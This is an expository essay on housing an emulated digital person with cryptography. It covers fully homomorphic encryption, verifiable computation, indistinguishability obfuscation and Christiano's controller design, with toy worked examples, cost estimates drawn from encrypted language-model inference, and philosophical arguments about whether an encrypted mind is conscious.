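Trusted hardware has to hold a readable copy of the person inside the machine, and a patient host may eventually reach it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs no readable copy, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any computation, so a host could in principle run a whole person this way without being able to read their thoughts. The UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation traces the idea to Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos in 1978. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allowed both operations.

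### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

A toy scheme shows how this works. Alice wants to encrypt single digits, and her arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result, so 3 × 4 gives 2. Her secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10, which cryptographers call noise, and then a random multiple of 1,009. To decrypt, she divides by 1,009 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

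She encrypts 3 as 3 + 20 + (7 × 1,009) = 7,086, and 4 as 4 + 10 + (5 × 1,009) = 5,059. Someone who doesn't know the key can calculate with these two numbers.

| Operation on the ciphertexts | Result | Remainder after dividing by 1,009 | Decrypted digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,086 + 5,059 | 12,145 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| 7,086 × 5,059 | 35,848,074 | 322 | 2 | 2 |
| 35,848,074 × 5,059 | 181,355,406,366 | 472 | 2 | 8 |

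The last row fails because of the noise. The remainders of the original ciphertexts were 23 and 14. Adding the ciphertexts added these remainders, and multiplying them multiplied the remainders. After the second multiplication the remainder should have been 322 × 14 = 4,508, but that is larger than the key, so it wrapped round to 472, which changed the last digit from 8 to 2.

Alice needs the noise because without it every encryption of zero would be an exact multiple of 1,009, and anyone with two or three of them could find the key by looking for a common divisor. Real schemes use far larger numbers, so that nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. Alice can also publish a list of encryptions of zero as a public key. Other people can then encrypt a digit for her by adding a few of these to it.

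### Resetting the noise

Gentry's solution to the growing noise, called bootstrapping, relies on decryption being a computation that takes a ciphertext and a key and produces a digit. Alice gives the host an encrypted copy of her secret key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the host uses the encrypted key to run the decryption procedure on it inside the encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same digit, whose only noise comes from running the procedure. If the procedure is short enough to leave room for at least one more multiplication, the host can alternate between calculating and bootstrapping indefinitely.

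The host must bootstrap before the noise overflows, because bootstrapping cannot correct a digit that is already wrong. The method also assumes that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself. Cryptographers call this assumption circular security and rely on it without a proof.

Most work on encrypted language models uses CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and tolerates small errors in them. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) put 16,384 numbers in each ciphertext and could do 13 multiplications in a row between bootstraps. One bootstrap took 368 milliseconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

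### Advancing a mind without reading it

A host could run a digital person under FHE as follows.

1. Somebody the person trusts creates the keys, encrypts the state S[0] and gives the host the ciphertexts, the public key and the material it needs for bootstrapping. The secret key stays elsewhere.
2. Friends use the public key to encrypt whatever they want the person to see or hear.
3. The host runs the program C on the encrypted state and input, bootstrapping as it goes. This gives it an encrypted S[1] and an encrypted output.
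4. It feeds the encrypted S[1] back into C and repeats. Nobody decrypts anything between steps.
5. The host sends the encrypted outputs to the holder of the secret key, who decrypts them.

A 2017 mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describes a scenario in which someone hands over an encrypted brain-state file and gets it back with a year of life added. The closest system anyone has built is Kanpak and Unat's encrypted language model. With earlier encrypted models, the customer had to decrypt each token (a word or part of one) and send it back. Kanpak and Unat's system selects each token itself, writes it into the encrypted state and continues while the customer is offline.

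The host can still observe which program it is running, how fast the program runs and when messages arrive, but not what the state contains. Under the usual security assumptions, it could not distinguish an encrypted person from a file of encrypted zeros.

Whoever holds the secret key can still decrypt the whole mind as well as the outputs, so Christiano's design hides the key in the controller. Also, nothing so far forces the host to run C. FHE is designed to let people without the key change encrypted values, so a host that knew which ciphertexts held the neurons involved in pain could increase their activity without being able to read them.

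A dishonest host can also attack secrecy this way. It could write a program that searches the encrypted memory for a password and copies it into the person's next email, all under encryption. The key holder would then decrypt the email and send it out. CKKS adds another danger because its small errors carry information about the key. Kanpak and Unat note that an attacker who sees decrypted results can use these errors to recover the key. They avoid the attack by never returning results to the server, but a digital person who talks to the outside world cannot do that. The key holder could hide the errors by adding fresh random noise to each output, which would make the output somewhat less precise.

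### Proving that the right program ran

Verifiable computation deals with a dishonest host. The host produces a short proof that it ran a particular program on a particular input, and anyone can check the proof with much less work than it takes to run the program.

Matrix multiplication is the simplest example. Multiplying two tables of numbers with 10,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes a trillion multiplications. If a host claims that A × B = C, a friend can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. That takes 300 million multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost certainly fail the test, because the host did not know r when it chose C.

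General proof systems apply the same idea to whole programs. The host encodes every intermediate value of the computation in a polynomial and commits to it with a hash. The friend then asks for the polynomial's value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the friend chooses from 10^18 points, a cheating host has about one chance in 10^15 of passing each test. The proof for one step can also confirm that the previous proof was valid, so a friend could check a single proof for a day of 864 million steps.

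Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. In 2024, zkLLM, a system from the University of Waterloo, took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof of under 200 kilobytes for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A GPU does the run in roughly a second or less, so proving it took about a thousand times as long. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano imagined that the overhead of delegated computation might be closer to a factor of 2 than 100. This is plausible for very regular calculations such as matrix multiplication, where the prover has little extra work to do, but nobody has achieved anything close to it for a computation like a brain.

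A proof that the host ran a computation correctly provides integrity but not secrecy, because the host needs the intermediate values to write the proof. "Zero-knowledge" proofs hide those values from the verifier, but a digital person needs them hidden from the host. To provide both secrecy and integrity, the host would have to prove that it did the right arithmetic on ciphertexts, and that arithmetic is already thousands of times larger than the original. A valid proof also doesn't show that the computation started from the latest state, so it doesn't prevent rewinding.

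Running the same person on three hosts may provide a check that takes less computation. Normally each host would have a readable copy of the person, but under FHE each has only ciphertext. The calculations are deterministic, so all three should produce identical ciphertexts at every step, and a friend could compare their hashes. This would triple the computation rather than multiply it by a thousand. The check would fail if all three hosts cheated in the same way.

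### What encrypted computing costs now

Language models are the largest programs that anyone routinely tries to run under FHE. The times in the table come from *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *MOAI* (2026), and Kanpak and Unat. The slowdowns are rough estimates that assume an H100 working on unencrypted data takes 0.03 seconds for the first task, a few milliseconds per GPT-2 small token and about 10 milliseconds per Llama-3-8B token.

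| System | Task | GPU time | Rough slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 366 seconds | 12,000 |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small writes one token | 544 seconds | 100,000 or more |
| *MOAI* | Llama-3-8B processes one token | About 770 seconds, adding up its listed operations | 80,000 |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-8B writes one token | At least 1,569 seconds, calculated but not run | 150,000 |

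Fan and colleagues get the lowest figure partly because 128 tokens fill the ciphertexts well. Unlike theirs, Kanpak and Unat's system also chooses each token under encryption. It takes more than an hour to process the prompt, then generates 6.6 tokens an hour.

Better software is quickly reducing these times. Fan and colleagues made their system 4.5 times as fast as an earlier design on the same chip by rearranging the numbers within the ciphertexts. Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, mainly by avoiding unnecessary bootstraps. Spreading the work over more chips has helped less. On a very small model, two to four H100s were only 9 to 13% faster than one, though larger models should gain more. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that plans this division of work automatically.

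Dedicated chips could help too. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated one called Heracles, which performed basic FHE operations up to 5,000 times as fast as an Intel server processor. GPUs already do FHE much faster than server processors, so the gain over the systems in the table would be far smaller.

Christiano guessed in 2021 that FHE would eventually slow a computation down by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The smallest slowdown in the table is about 12 times the top of that range, and the others are around 100 times the top. His guess could still prove right, since it was about where the technology will end up. The times in the table also include no protection against a host that runs a different program, because both groups assume a server that follows instructions and only tries to eavesdrop.

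### The bill for one person

Encryption increases the computation needed to emulate a human even before its overhead is counted. The lower estimates of computing power assumed that a program would skip synapses while no signal arrived. An encrypted program can't do this, because skipping them would show the host which synapses are active and so expose the person's thinking. Kanpak and Unat's server similarly has to process every word in the vocabulary so that the chosen word stays hidden from it. The overhead should therefore be applied to the full calculation, which needs about 209,000 H100s, rather than to 10^18 operations per second, which about 15,000 could manage.

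The table lists memory separately because ciphertexts are larger than the numbers they encrypt, by a factor that has little to do with the slowdown. It starts from 4 petabytes, the memory of 50,000 H100s.

| Overhead | Chips for computation if the host could skip inactive synapses | Chips for computation if it could not | Chips for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150,000 | 2.1 million | 500,000 |
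| 1,000 | 15 million | 209 million | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 1.5 billion | 21 billion | 5 billion |

Suppose the world's AI chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s, about twice what the research group Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. At an overhead of 10, running one encrypted person would take 7% of those chips and cost about $4 million an hour. At 1,000, the top of Christiano's range for FHE, it would take seven times the world's supply. At 100,000, close to the overhead of several current systems, it would take 700 times the supply. Combining FHE at an overhead of 1,000 with proofs at an overhead of 100 would also bring the total to 100,000.

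The actual expansion in memory falls between the first two rows. *Cachemir* (2026), another encrypted language model, packs 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext, which consists of 2 × 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits each. That is about 880 bytes per number, 220 times the size of an ordinary four-byte number. At that size, a digital person's state would fill 11 million H100s, more than a third of the assumed world supply. A host could store the ciphertexts in a shorter form, but would have to bootstrap them before computing much on them.

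Running the person slowly would require less computing power, and they would not feel the difference. At an overhead of 1,000, the world's chips could run one person at about a seventh of human speed. At 100,000, a day of their life would take almost two years. Slowing the person down would not reduce the memory needed in the same way, though at very low speeds the host could keep most of the state on disks, which are much cheaper than chips.

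### How a brain differs from a language model

These estimates use overheads from language models, and the overheads for a brain would probably be higher. Fan and colleagues' server keeps the model's weights unencrypted and encrypts only the customer's text, but a digital person's synapses would need to be encrypted too. If Llama's 8 billion weights took 880 bytes each, they would fill 88 H100s instead of fitting on one.

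Synapses also change constantly, so the host has to keep refreshing their encrypted values. Suppose each of 170 trillion synapses has one changing value, and each step uses up one multiplication. With Kanpak and Unat's settings, the host would have to refresh each value by bootstrapping it every 13 steps. One H100 can refresh about 44,000 values a second, so real-time emulation would take about three trillion H100s, or 14 million times as many as the unencrypted emulation. A language model does far more arithmetic for each value it refreshes, whereas a synapse in this brain model needs only about eight operations per step. Updating synapses every ten milliseconds instead of every tenth of a millisecond would cut the refreshing by a factor of 100, if the model still worked with the longer steps.

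Thresholds are also hard to compute in CKKS, which can only add and multiply, so it has to replace every other function with a polynomial. Fan and colleagues do this for the smooth functions in Llama. The replacement barely harmed the model's predictions without encryption, but they have not yet reported results for the fully encrypted version. A neuron's firing is a sudden jump from 0 to 1, and any polynomial that approximates it will be wrong by at least a half somewhere near the jump. Other FHE schemes can look up exact values in an encrypted table during the bootstrap, and *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) adapts this method to GPUs. Checking 86 billion neurons at every step would take 860 trillion lookups a second. Even if one GPU could do a million a second, this would require 860 million GPUs.

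Some features of a brain simulation would make it easier to run encrypted. Christiano points out that the encryption must hide the brain's state from the host, but not the fact that the host is simulating a brain. The program applies the same few rules to billions of neurons, which suits encryption schemes that operate on thousands of numbers at once. He also expects each step to need only a short chain of operations. Each step of an emulation is the same size, whereas a language model's work grows with the length of its text. Engineers could therefore work out the best schedule of bootstraps once and reuse it for the person's whole life.

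Small random errors might do little harm, because real neurons are noisy too. Systematic errors are more worrying. One of Kanpak and Unat's test steps produced the wrong word even though its internal state had a similarity of 0.9997 out of 1 to the correct one. A slight bias in each step could slowly change an encrypted person's character, and there would be no unencrypted version to compare them with.

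Letting the host see the wiring would reduce the computation most. If the host knows which neurons connect, it only has to process 170 trillion synapses. If it must treat every pair of neurons as possibly connected, it has to process about 40 million times as many connections. Cryptographic methods for passing hidden messages along hidden routes need much less computation than trying every pair, but they still need a lot. A published wiring diagram could identify the person and might reveal some of what they have learned. Someone might accept a standard public map of the long-range connections and hide only the local ones, though neuroscientists can't yet say how much that would reveal.

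Christiano says he would not be surprised if clever use of such structure brought the total slowdown to a factor of 2, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. A factor of 2 would require methods that no one has described. A person emulated soon after the technology becomes possible could not live under FHE, but might still use it for small things, such as keeping a diary or checking messages.

### Whether anyone is there

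Encryption raises a puzzle about consciousness that ordinary emulation does not. Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, credits the puzzle to his former student Andy Drucker. Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. The puzzle is whether the computer is producing your consciousness, when to everybody here it seems to be turning one meaningless string into another.

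Whether encryption removes consciousness matters to anyone who plans to live this way, because if it does, a perfectly private home would have no conscious occupant. The question is a puzzle for functionalists, but not for people who think no digital computer can be conscious, since their answer is the same with or without encryption.

jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that someone is there.

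1. Suppose an ordinary emulation is conscious. Now encrypt it and leave the key beside the computer. The encryption is only an extra layer of software, and anyone can decrypt the results. A company that encrypted its emulated workers could hardly claim to have got their work done, perhaps including essays about consciousness, without anybody experiencing it.
2. Move the key a centimetre away, and then another, until it is a light year away. It would be strange if one particular centimetre ended the experience, or if the experience faded with distance while the results stayed the same.
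3. Destroy the key. The computer cannot be affected at once by something that happens a light year away, so the experience should continue.

The argument depends mainly on its first step, which a functionalist could reject by holding that a mind needs the right physical organisation as well as the right results. Chalmers's gradual replacement keeps one artificial part for each neuron, but FHE does not, because each ciphertext mixes thousands of values together and changing one neuron's voltage scrambles the whole ciphertext. *Representation biases* (2025), a paper about interpreting brains and neural networks, uses FHE as its extreme example of a computation that has no simple relation to the patterns an observer can see. The replacement argument therefore does not by itself cover encrypted minds.

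The later steps are stronger than they look. The host never uses the secret key in readable form, even when the key is next to the machine, so moving it away doesn't change the computation. Destroying the key doesn't remove it completely, because the host keeps an encrypted copy for bootstrapping. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the key from that copy and read the mind.

Vanessa Kosoy reaches the opposite conclusion in a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. On her account, the universe is running a program only if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Whether history would have been different depends on what the person in question, Alice, knows about physics and mathematics. Without the key, Alice can't predict how her choices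 would change the ciphertexts, which look random to her whatever she chooses. Kosoy concludes that Alice should expect to experience nothing unless she knows the key or could work it out.

This is a sketch of an argument, as she says. It also oddly implies that if a friend sent the encrypted Alice a message containing the key, Alice would begin to have experiences on reading it, although the same program had been processing her thoughts all along. Defining consciousness by what the subject can predict seems to confuse having an experience with being able to find its physical traces. Few biological people could say how their choices show up in their neurons.

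An older worry about functionalism is that, with a complicated enough codebook, someone could interpret the atoms of a rock as performing any computation. Perhaps an encrypted mind also exists only in the codebook. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified version of FHE that no algorithm can produce the experiences of a particular human being. This kind of argument is strongest when the key is as long as the data, because then the same ciphertext could decode equally well to agony or delight. In a working FHE scheme, a key of 65,536 small numbers decodes petabytes of state at every step of a life, and it would also have worked for inputs the person never received. A functionalist therefore has a good reason to count the encrypted person as a mind and not the rock, whose codebook would already have to contain the entire life.

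Aaronson also speculates that a conscious system may have to constantly amplify microscopic events into permanent records, so that nobody could copy or reverse it perfectly. Those events would happen outside the encryption and leak information, so a conscious encrypted brain "might no longer work". He says he has no convincing argument for this requirement from first principles. It would also rule out consciousness in an ordinary digital emulation that a host can copy exactly, so it isn't specific to encryption.

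jessicata's own concern is what follows if encrypted minds are conscious. Such a person would know things, including what she was looking at, that nobody could work out in a reasonable time from a complete physical description of the computer. jessicata sees three possible explanations: facts about minds are hard to compute even from everything that is real, or reality has more computing power than physics allows, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. The first seems the least costly. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors even if nobody can find them, and a physical state could determine a mind in the same way. jessicata finds this unsatisfying because some extra computation seems to be necessary to produce the experience. But only an outsider who wants to read the mind needs the extra computation. The person's own thinking takes place on the host's chips.

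The same post by Aaronson describes a case from the physicist Daniel Gottesman that separates these two points of view. Alice has some encrypted emails but not the private key needed to read them. She uploads herself, encrypts the upload with the same public key and lets it read the emails inside the encryption. If encrypted minds are conscious, the upload knows what is in the emails but can't tell anyone outside without breaking the cipher. Aaronson uses the case to defend the claim that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate anything in nature. He thinks the upload's private knowledge raises a question about minds, not physics. The case also suggests that people who share a host should each have their own key, because otherwise the host could feed one person's encrypted thoughts to another.

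These arguments do not settle whether ordinary emulations are conscious, but someone who accepts that they are has little reason to think encryption changes that. The precautions for uncertain cases should therefore apply to encrypted minds as well. Destroying the key does not stop the emulation. If a fire destroyed the only copy of the key, the host's computers could keep running a person for years while nobody could read anything they said, so the key holder should agree with the host beforehand on how long it may continue without a decrypted reply.

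## Sealing the person and the home in an obfuscated program

Under FHE, somebody still has to hold the secret key, which decrypts the person's memories as well as what they say. If a friend held the key, a court could order the friend to surrender it, and the person couldn't communicate with the outside world while the friend was offline.

Dividing the key among a committee does not remove the problem, as Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi, cryptographers at the Ethereum Foundation, explain in their project proposal *MachinaIO*. If decryption needs every member, one member who loses a share can silence the person permanently. If it needs only some of them, that many members can secretly collude, as the hosts could in multiparty computation.

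The remaining option is to put the key inside a program that the host runs. The program would decrypt only what the person chose to say. But a host can inspect everything an ordinary program does, so it could copy the key. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that it still works but its secrets stay hidden. Engineers have tried for years to hide the keys of standard ciphers this way. *OBSCURE* (Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that practical attacks, many fully automated, have broken every design that academics have published.

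### Black-box obfuscation

Ideally, the scrambled code would be no more useful to the host than a locked box that answers questions. Cryptographers call this ideal or black-box obfuscation. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. The obfuscator is secure in this sense if, for every attacker A, there is a simulator S with a similar running time such that

A(O(P)) ≈ S^P(size of P)

The left side is what the attacker concludes from studying the code. The right side is what the simulator concludes from only the program's length and its outputs on inputs the simulator chooses. The symbol ≈ means that nobody can tell the two apart in a reasonable time.

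In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs that share two secret numbers, α and β, each 128 bits long.

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and otherwise returns 0.
- D(P) takes another program P as its input, runs P on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β.

Anyone who has the code of both programs, however badly scrambled, can feed C to D and get 1. If C is replaced with a program that always returns 0, D returns 0, so the code holder notices at once. Someone who can only give the two programs inputs and see their outputs would have to guess α to notice, with about one chance in 3 × 10^38 on each try. The code therefore reveals something that the box does not, and no scrambling can prevent this, because scrambled code still has to work when D runs it. Barak and his colleagues then merged C and D into one program.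 Its code was too long to fit in its own input, so they had it process the code in small encrypted pieces.

The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program might still be safe. Barak and his colleagues also built contrived encryption and signature schemes whose keys can be recovered no matter which obfuscator is used, so the designer of a home would have to choose ciphers carefully.

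### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same 2001 work proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This does not directly guarantee that an obfuscated program hides the secrets inside it.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can still hide a program's secrets indirectly. Suppose one program contains a password and checks whether the user has typed it. A second program contains only a fingerprint of the password and checks whether the user's entry has the same fingerprint. If no other entry has that fingerprint, the two programs behave identically, and a programmer can pad the shorter one until their sizes match. The second program doesn't reveal the password to anyone who cannot reverse the fingerprint. iO makes the obfuscated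 versions of the two programs indistinguishable, so the obfuscated first program doesn't reveal the password either. This holds even if nobody writes the second program, as long as such a program exists.

An obfuscator of this kind exists if speed does not matter. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains that it could search all circuits of the given size and output the first one, in alphabetical order, that computes the same function. Equivalent programs of the same size would then be turned into the same circuit. The search would take longer than the age of the universe for all but tiny programs, so the question was whether a fast obfuscator exists.

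Cryptographers published many candidate constructions from 2013 onwards, but each depended on a new assumption its designers had invented for it, and other cryptographers broke several of the candidates. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons.

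| Assumption | What an attacker should be unable to do |
|---|---|
| SXDH | In certain mathematical groups, tell g^(xy) from a random element after seeing g^x and g^y |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell the results of linear equations in secret numbers from random numbers, when every result is slightly wrong |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields | Do the same when most results are exact and a few are completely random |
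| Very simple pseudorandom generators | Tell a long string from a random one, when it comes from a shorter secret and each of its bits depends on only a few bits of that secret |

Earlier researchers had shown that three of these assumptions, without LPN, would be enough if someone could also build a special pseudorandom generator. The groups in the first assumption allow only one multiplication of hidden numbers, so the generator could multiply no more than two secrets together. Jain, Lin and Sahai built it by hiding the secret with LPN. Because LPN errors are rare, a short list of corrections can undo them.

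Their theorem assumes that all four problems are hard even for attackers with far more time than cryptographers usually allow. A large quantum computer could break one of them, SXDH, using Shor's algorithm. This is a serious weakness for a digital person, whose host could keep the obfuscated file until it had such a machine. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) calls the existence of iO that resists quantum computers the main open question in the field. The current candidates based on lattices, the mathematics behind LWE, all need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

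### The controller

iO applies to circuits, which take one input of fixed length, do a fixed amount of work and stop. A digital person goes on living. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano therefore obfuscates a single step and lets the host repeat it. C here is the program that advances both the person and the home. The obfuscated controller, C′, contains C and a secret key. When the host supplies a sealed state S′[t] and an input, the controller does the following.

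1. It checks the signature on S′[t] and stops if the signature is wrong.
2. It decrypts S′[t] to get S[t].
3. It applies C to S[t] and the input, which gives S[t+1] and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs S[t+1], which gives S′[t+1].
5. It returns S′[t+1] and the output to the host.

A toy version replaces the person with a single neuron, whose state is a voltage. C adds the input to the voltage, and if the total reaches 50, the neuron sends a pulse and resets to 0. The controller encrypts a voltage by adding 58 and keeping the last two digits. In place of a signature, it uses a secret tag, which it computes by multiplying the encrypted number by 73, adding 19 and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. A friend seals a starting voltage of 30 as (88, 80) and gives it to the host.

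| Host supplies | Inside the controller | Host receives |
|---|---|---|
| (88, 80) and input 15 | The tag is right; the voltage is 30 and rises to 45 | (3, 36), no pulse |
| (3, 36) and input 9 | The tag is right; the voltage is 45 and reaches 54, so the neuron fires and resets to 0 | (58, 11) and a pulse |
| (4, 36) and input 9 | The tag for 4 should be 8, so the controller stops | Nothing |

In the last row, the host has tried to raise the neuron's voltage by adding one to the encrypted number. Without the secret numbers 73 and 19, it cannot work out the matching tag. Anyone with a few number-tag pairs could solve for this toy scheme's secrets, but a real scheme would resist this. A guess at a 128-bit tag would succeed about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts.

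The host can still present (88, 80) again with an input of 25 and see the neuron fire a step earlier. Both of the neuron's histories are valid, and the controller has no memory that would let it detect the repeat, so this design does not prevent rewinding or copying. The host also chooses the inputs and can stop the program at any time.

The computer running the home can also read its outputs, because the controller returns them unencrypted. If the person writes a private letter, the home has to encrypt it to the friend's public key inside C before sending it. Obfuscation also preserves a program's faults. If some malformed message would make the original home output its occupant's memories, the same message will work on the obfuscated one, and Christiano imagines an attacker trying trillions of inputs to find it. He thinks modern software would fail such a test unless the home was extremely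 simple. Nobody can patch the home after it is obfuscated unless its designers built in a way to accept signed updates.

### A small controller for a large computation

The simple design passes the whole person through the obfuscated program at every step. With a state of 4 petabytes, the controller would take in about 3 × 10^16 bits ten thousand times a second. Christiano's more efficient version does most of the computation under FHE and obfuscates only the part that checks and decrypts the results. Sanjam Garg and colleagues used the same split in 2013, in the first candidate for iO. Christiano sketches his version in a few lines, but one could fill in the details as follows.

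1. The host advances the person under FHE without needing the controller, which gives it a new encrypted state and an encrypted output.
2. It also produces a short proof that it did this correctly, starting from a particular state and input.
3. It gives the controller the hash of the old encrypted state with the controller's signature on it, the hash of the new one, the input, the encrypted output and the proof.
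4. If the signature and the proof are both valid, the controller signs the new hash and decrypts the output. It never decrypts the state.

The controller now handles kilobytes instead of petabytes, whatever the size of the brain. Since one proof can cover many steps, the host would need the controller only when a message went in or out. If checking a proof normally takes ten million operations and obfuscation multiplies this by 10^10, the controller would need 10^17 operations per check, which a thousand H100s could do in about a second and a half. Obfuscating the whole person with the same overhead would take more than 10^29 operations for each second of life. The hybrid still has to run the FHE computation and generate the proofs, which would take far more chips than the world has.

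Whoever runs the obfuscator sees the key first, so this step needs as much care as the scan. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose a similar small program for confidential transactions on Ethereum. They say several parties could share the job of obfuscating it, and the result would stay secure if at least one of them was honest. A digital person could split the job among friends, a charity and perhaps a court, none of whom would need to stay online afterwards. Suegami and Bottazzi also want one obfuscated program to serve every application, so nobody has to repeat the process for each new one.

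### Whether the key stays hidden

iO does not imply Christiano's claim that a host with the controller can only copy, rewind or stop the person. He leaves the proof "as an easy exercise for the reader", though he adds that these are dangerous words in cryptography.

For a single step, the claim is that the host learns only what it could learn by supplying inputs and watching the outputs, which is black-box security. If this held for every program C, the construction would be a black-box obfuscator for all programs, which Barak and his colleagues proved impossible. It could still hold for brain emulations, which have little in common with the contrived programs in the proof. A home that runs any program a visitor sends is a little more like those contrived programs.

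The password argument doesn't work here either, because it depends on an equivalent program that doesn't contain the secret. Any program that behaves like the controller must be able to open every sealed state. A controller with a different key is not equivalent, because it would reject (88, 80).

In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found a way around this kind of obstacle, called punctured programming. A punctured key works on every input except one, and reveals nothing about the answer for that input. The argument that the host cannot read a particular sealed state goes roughly as follows.

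1. Replace the controller's key with one punctured at that state, and write the correct answer for that state directly into the program. The program's behaviour has not changed, so under iO the host cannot notice.
2. The program no longer contains anything that can open that state. Replace the sealed state with an encryption of zeros, which the host cannot notice either if the cipher is sound.
3. Do the same for the other inputs.

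The third step causes trouble because, with inputs of L bits, the argument may need 2^L replacements, and the host's possible advantage adds up over all of them. If the input is 256 bits long and each replacement helps the host by at most one part in 2^128, the bound on the total advantage is 2^128, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Designers can compensate by making every component far stronger, but this also makes the components larger and slower. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* calls this problem the "input-length barrier" and says that it affects all known general constructions.

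Forged signatures also make security hard to prove. The proof would have to show that the controller behaves just like one that accepts only states it has signed itself, but in any ordinary scheme valid signatures also exist for made-up states, even though nobody can find them. iO guarantees nothing about programs that differ on even one input, including an input nobody can find. The hybrid has the same problem with short proofs, since false statements also have valid proofs that are too hard to find. In 2015 Venkata Koppula, Allison Lewko and Waters proved the security of a related design for long computations, but they had to invent new kinds of signature and hash to do it. A designer who wanted to use existing short proofs would probably have to assume that the obfuscator behaves like a black box for this one program, which is a bet, though perhaps a reasonable one.

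The way the controller gets its random numbers can expose the person. It needs them to encrypt each new state, but a circuit cannot generate randomness, so it has to compute them from a secret. If it used only the secret and the step number, a host could run step 500 twice with different inputs and get two states encrypted with the same random numbers. With many ciphers, subtracting one encrypted state from the other would show exactly where the two states differ. Computing the numbers from the secret and the whole state and input avoids this.

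### Programs that run for a lifetime

Recent theoretical work has tried to obfuscate long-running programs directly as Turing machines, which can take inputs of any length and run for any length of time. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, a 2025 conference paper by Abhishek Jain, Jin and colleagues, describes the progress so far. Cryptographers could already keep the size of the obfuscated program from growing with its running time, but it still grew with the size of the input. In 2022 Jain and Jin removed the dependence on input size for pairs of programs that can be proved equivalent in PV, a formal system for reasoning about efficient computations. The obfuscator doesn't need to see the proof, which only has to exist so that the security argument can follow its steps instead of going through every possible input.

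That construction still required an iO scheme strong enough to resist attackers with almost exponential running times. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) requires only iO that resists polynomial-time attackers, along with other standard assumptions. Its method reprograms an obfuscated function on all its inputs at once, whereas punctured programming does it one input at a time.

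For a digital person, a designer may not have to fix in advance how long the person will live or how many messages they will receive, and the security need not weaken as the messages mount up. The condition about proofs limits how much this helps. A designer could probably prove that two versions of a controller behave alike. But two versions of the same woman might differ only in that one is secretly in love. The guarantee would cover her secret only if no possible series of messages would ever reveal it, and nobody could prove that about a human brain. The result is also theoretical, because the obfuscator requires iO for circuits, and nobody has a usable version of that.

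### What has run so far

Christiano estimated, to an order of magnitude, that iO makes a program about 10^10 times slower. At that rate, the 209,000 H100s that could run a person in real time without obfuscation would take 12 days to simulate a tenth of a millisecond of that person's life, and more than 300 years to simulate one second.

Programmers have tried obfuscating very small circuits. *Idea* (2015), a conference paper, reports tests of the 2013 candidate and concludes that it was "far away from being practical". Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) calls the result by Jain, Lin and Sahai welcome as theory but states that simple calculations would take several days.

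The most serious attempt at working code is Machina iO, Suegami and Bottazzi's project at PSE, a research group within the Ethereum Foundation. Their scheme, Diamond iO, replaces a very slow part of earlier designs with matrix multiplication. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, from the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could learn everything it does by trying them all. The MachinaIO proposal notes that a controller would need to read proofs of more than 10 kilobytes, about 20,000 times the size of that four-bit input.

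The code also left out much of the scheme. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the code hid only a key instead of the whole circuit, and that its encrypted arithmetic could do only linear operations. It lacked the final stage that would turn the result into iO, one component could not be proved secure, and the security settings were perhaps too optimistic. The part that feeds in the input bits did match the theory. The six hours and 50 gigabytes were therefore measured on a partial prototype, and the full scheme would presumably need more.

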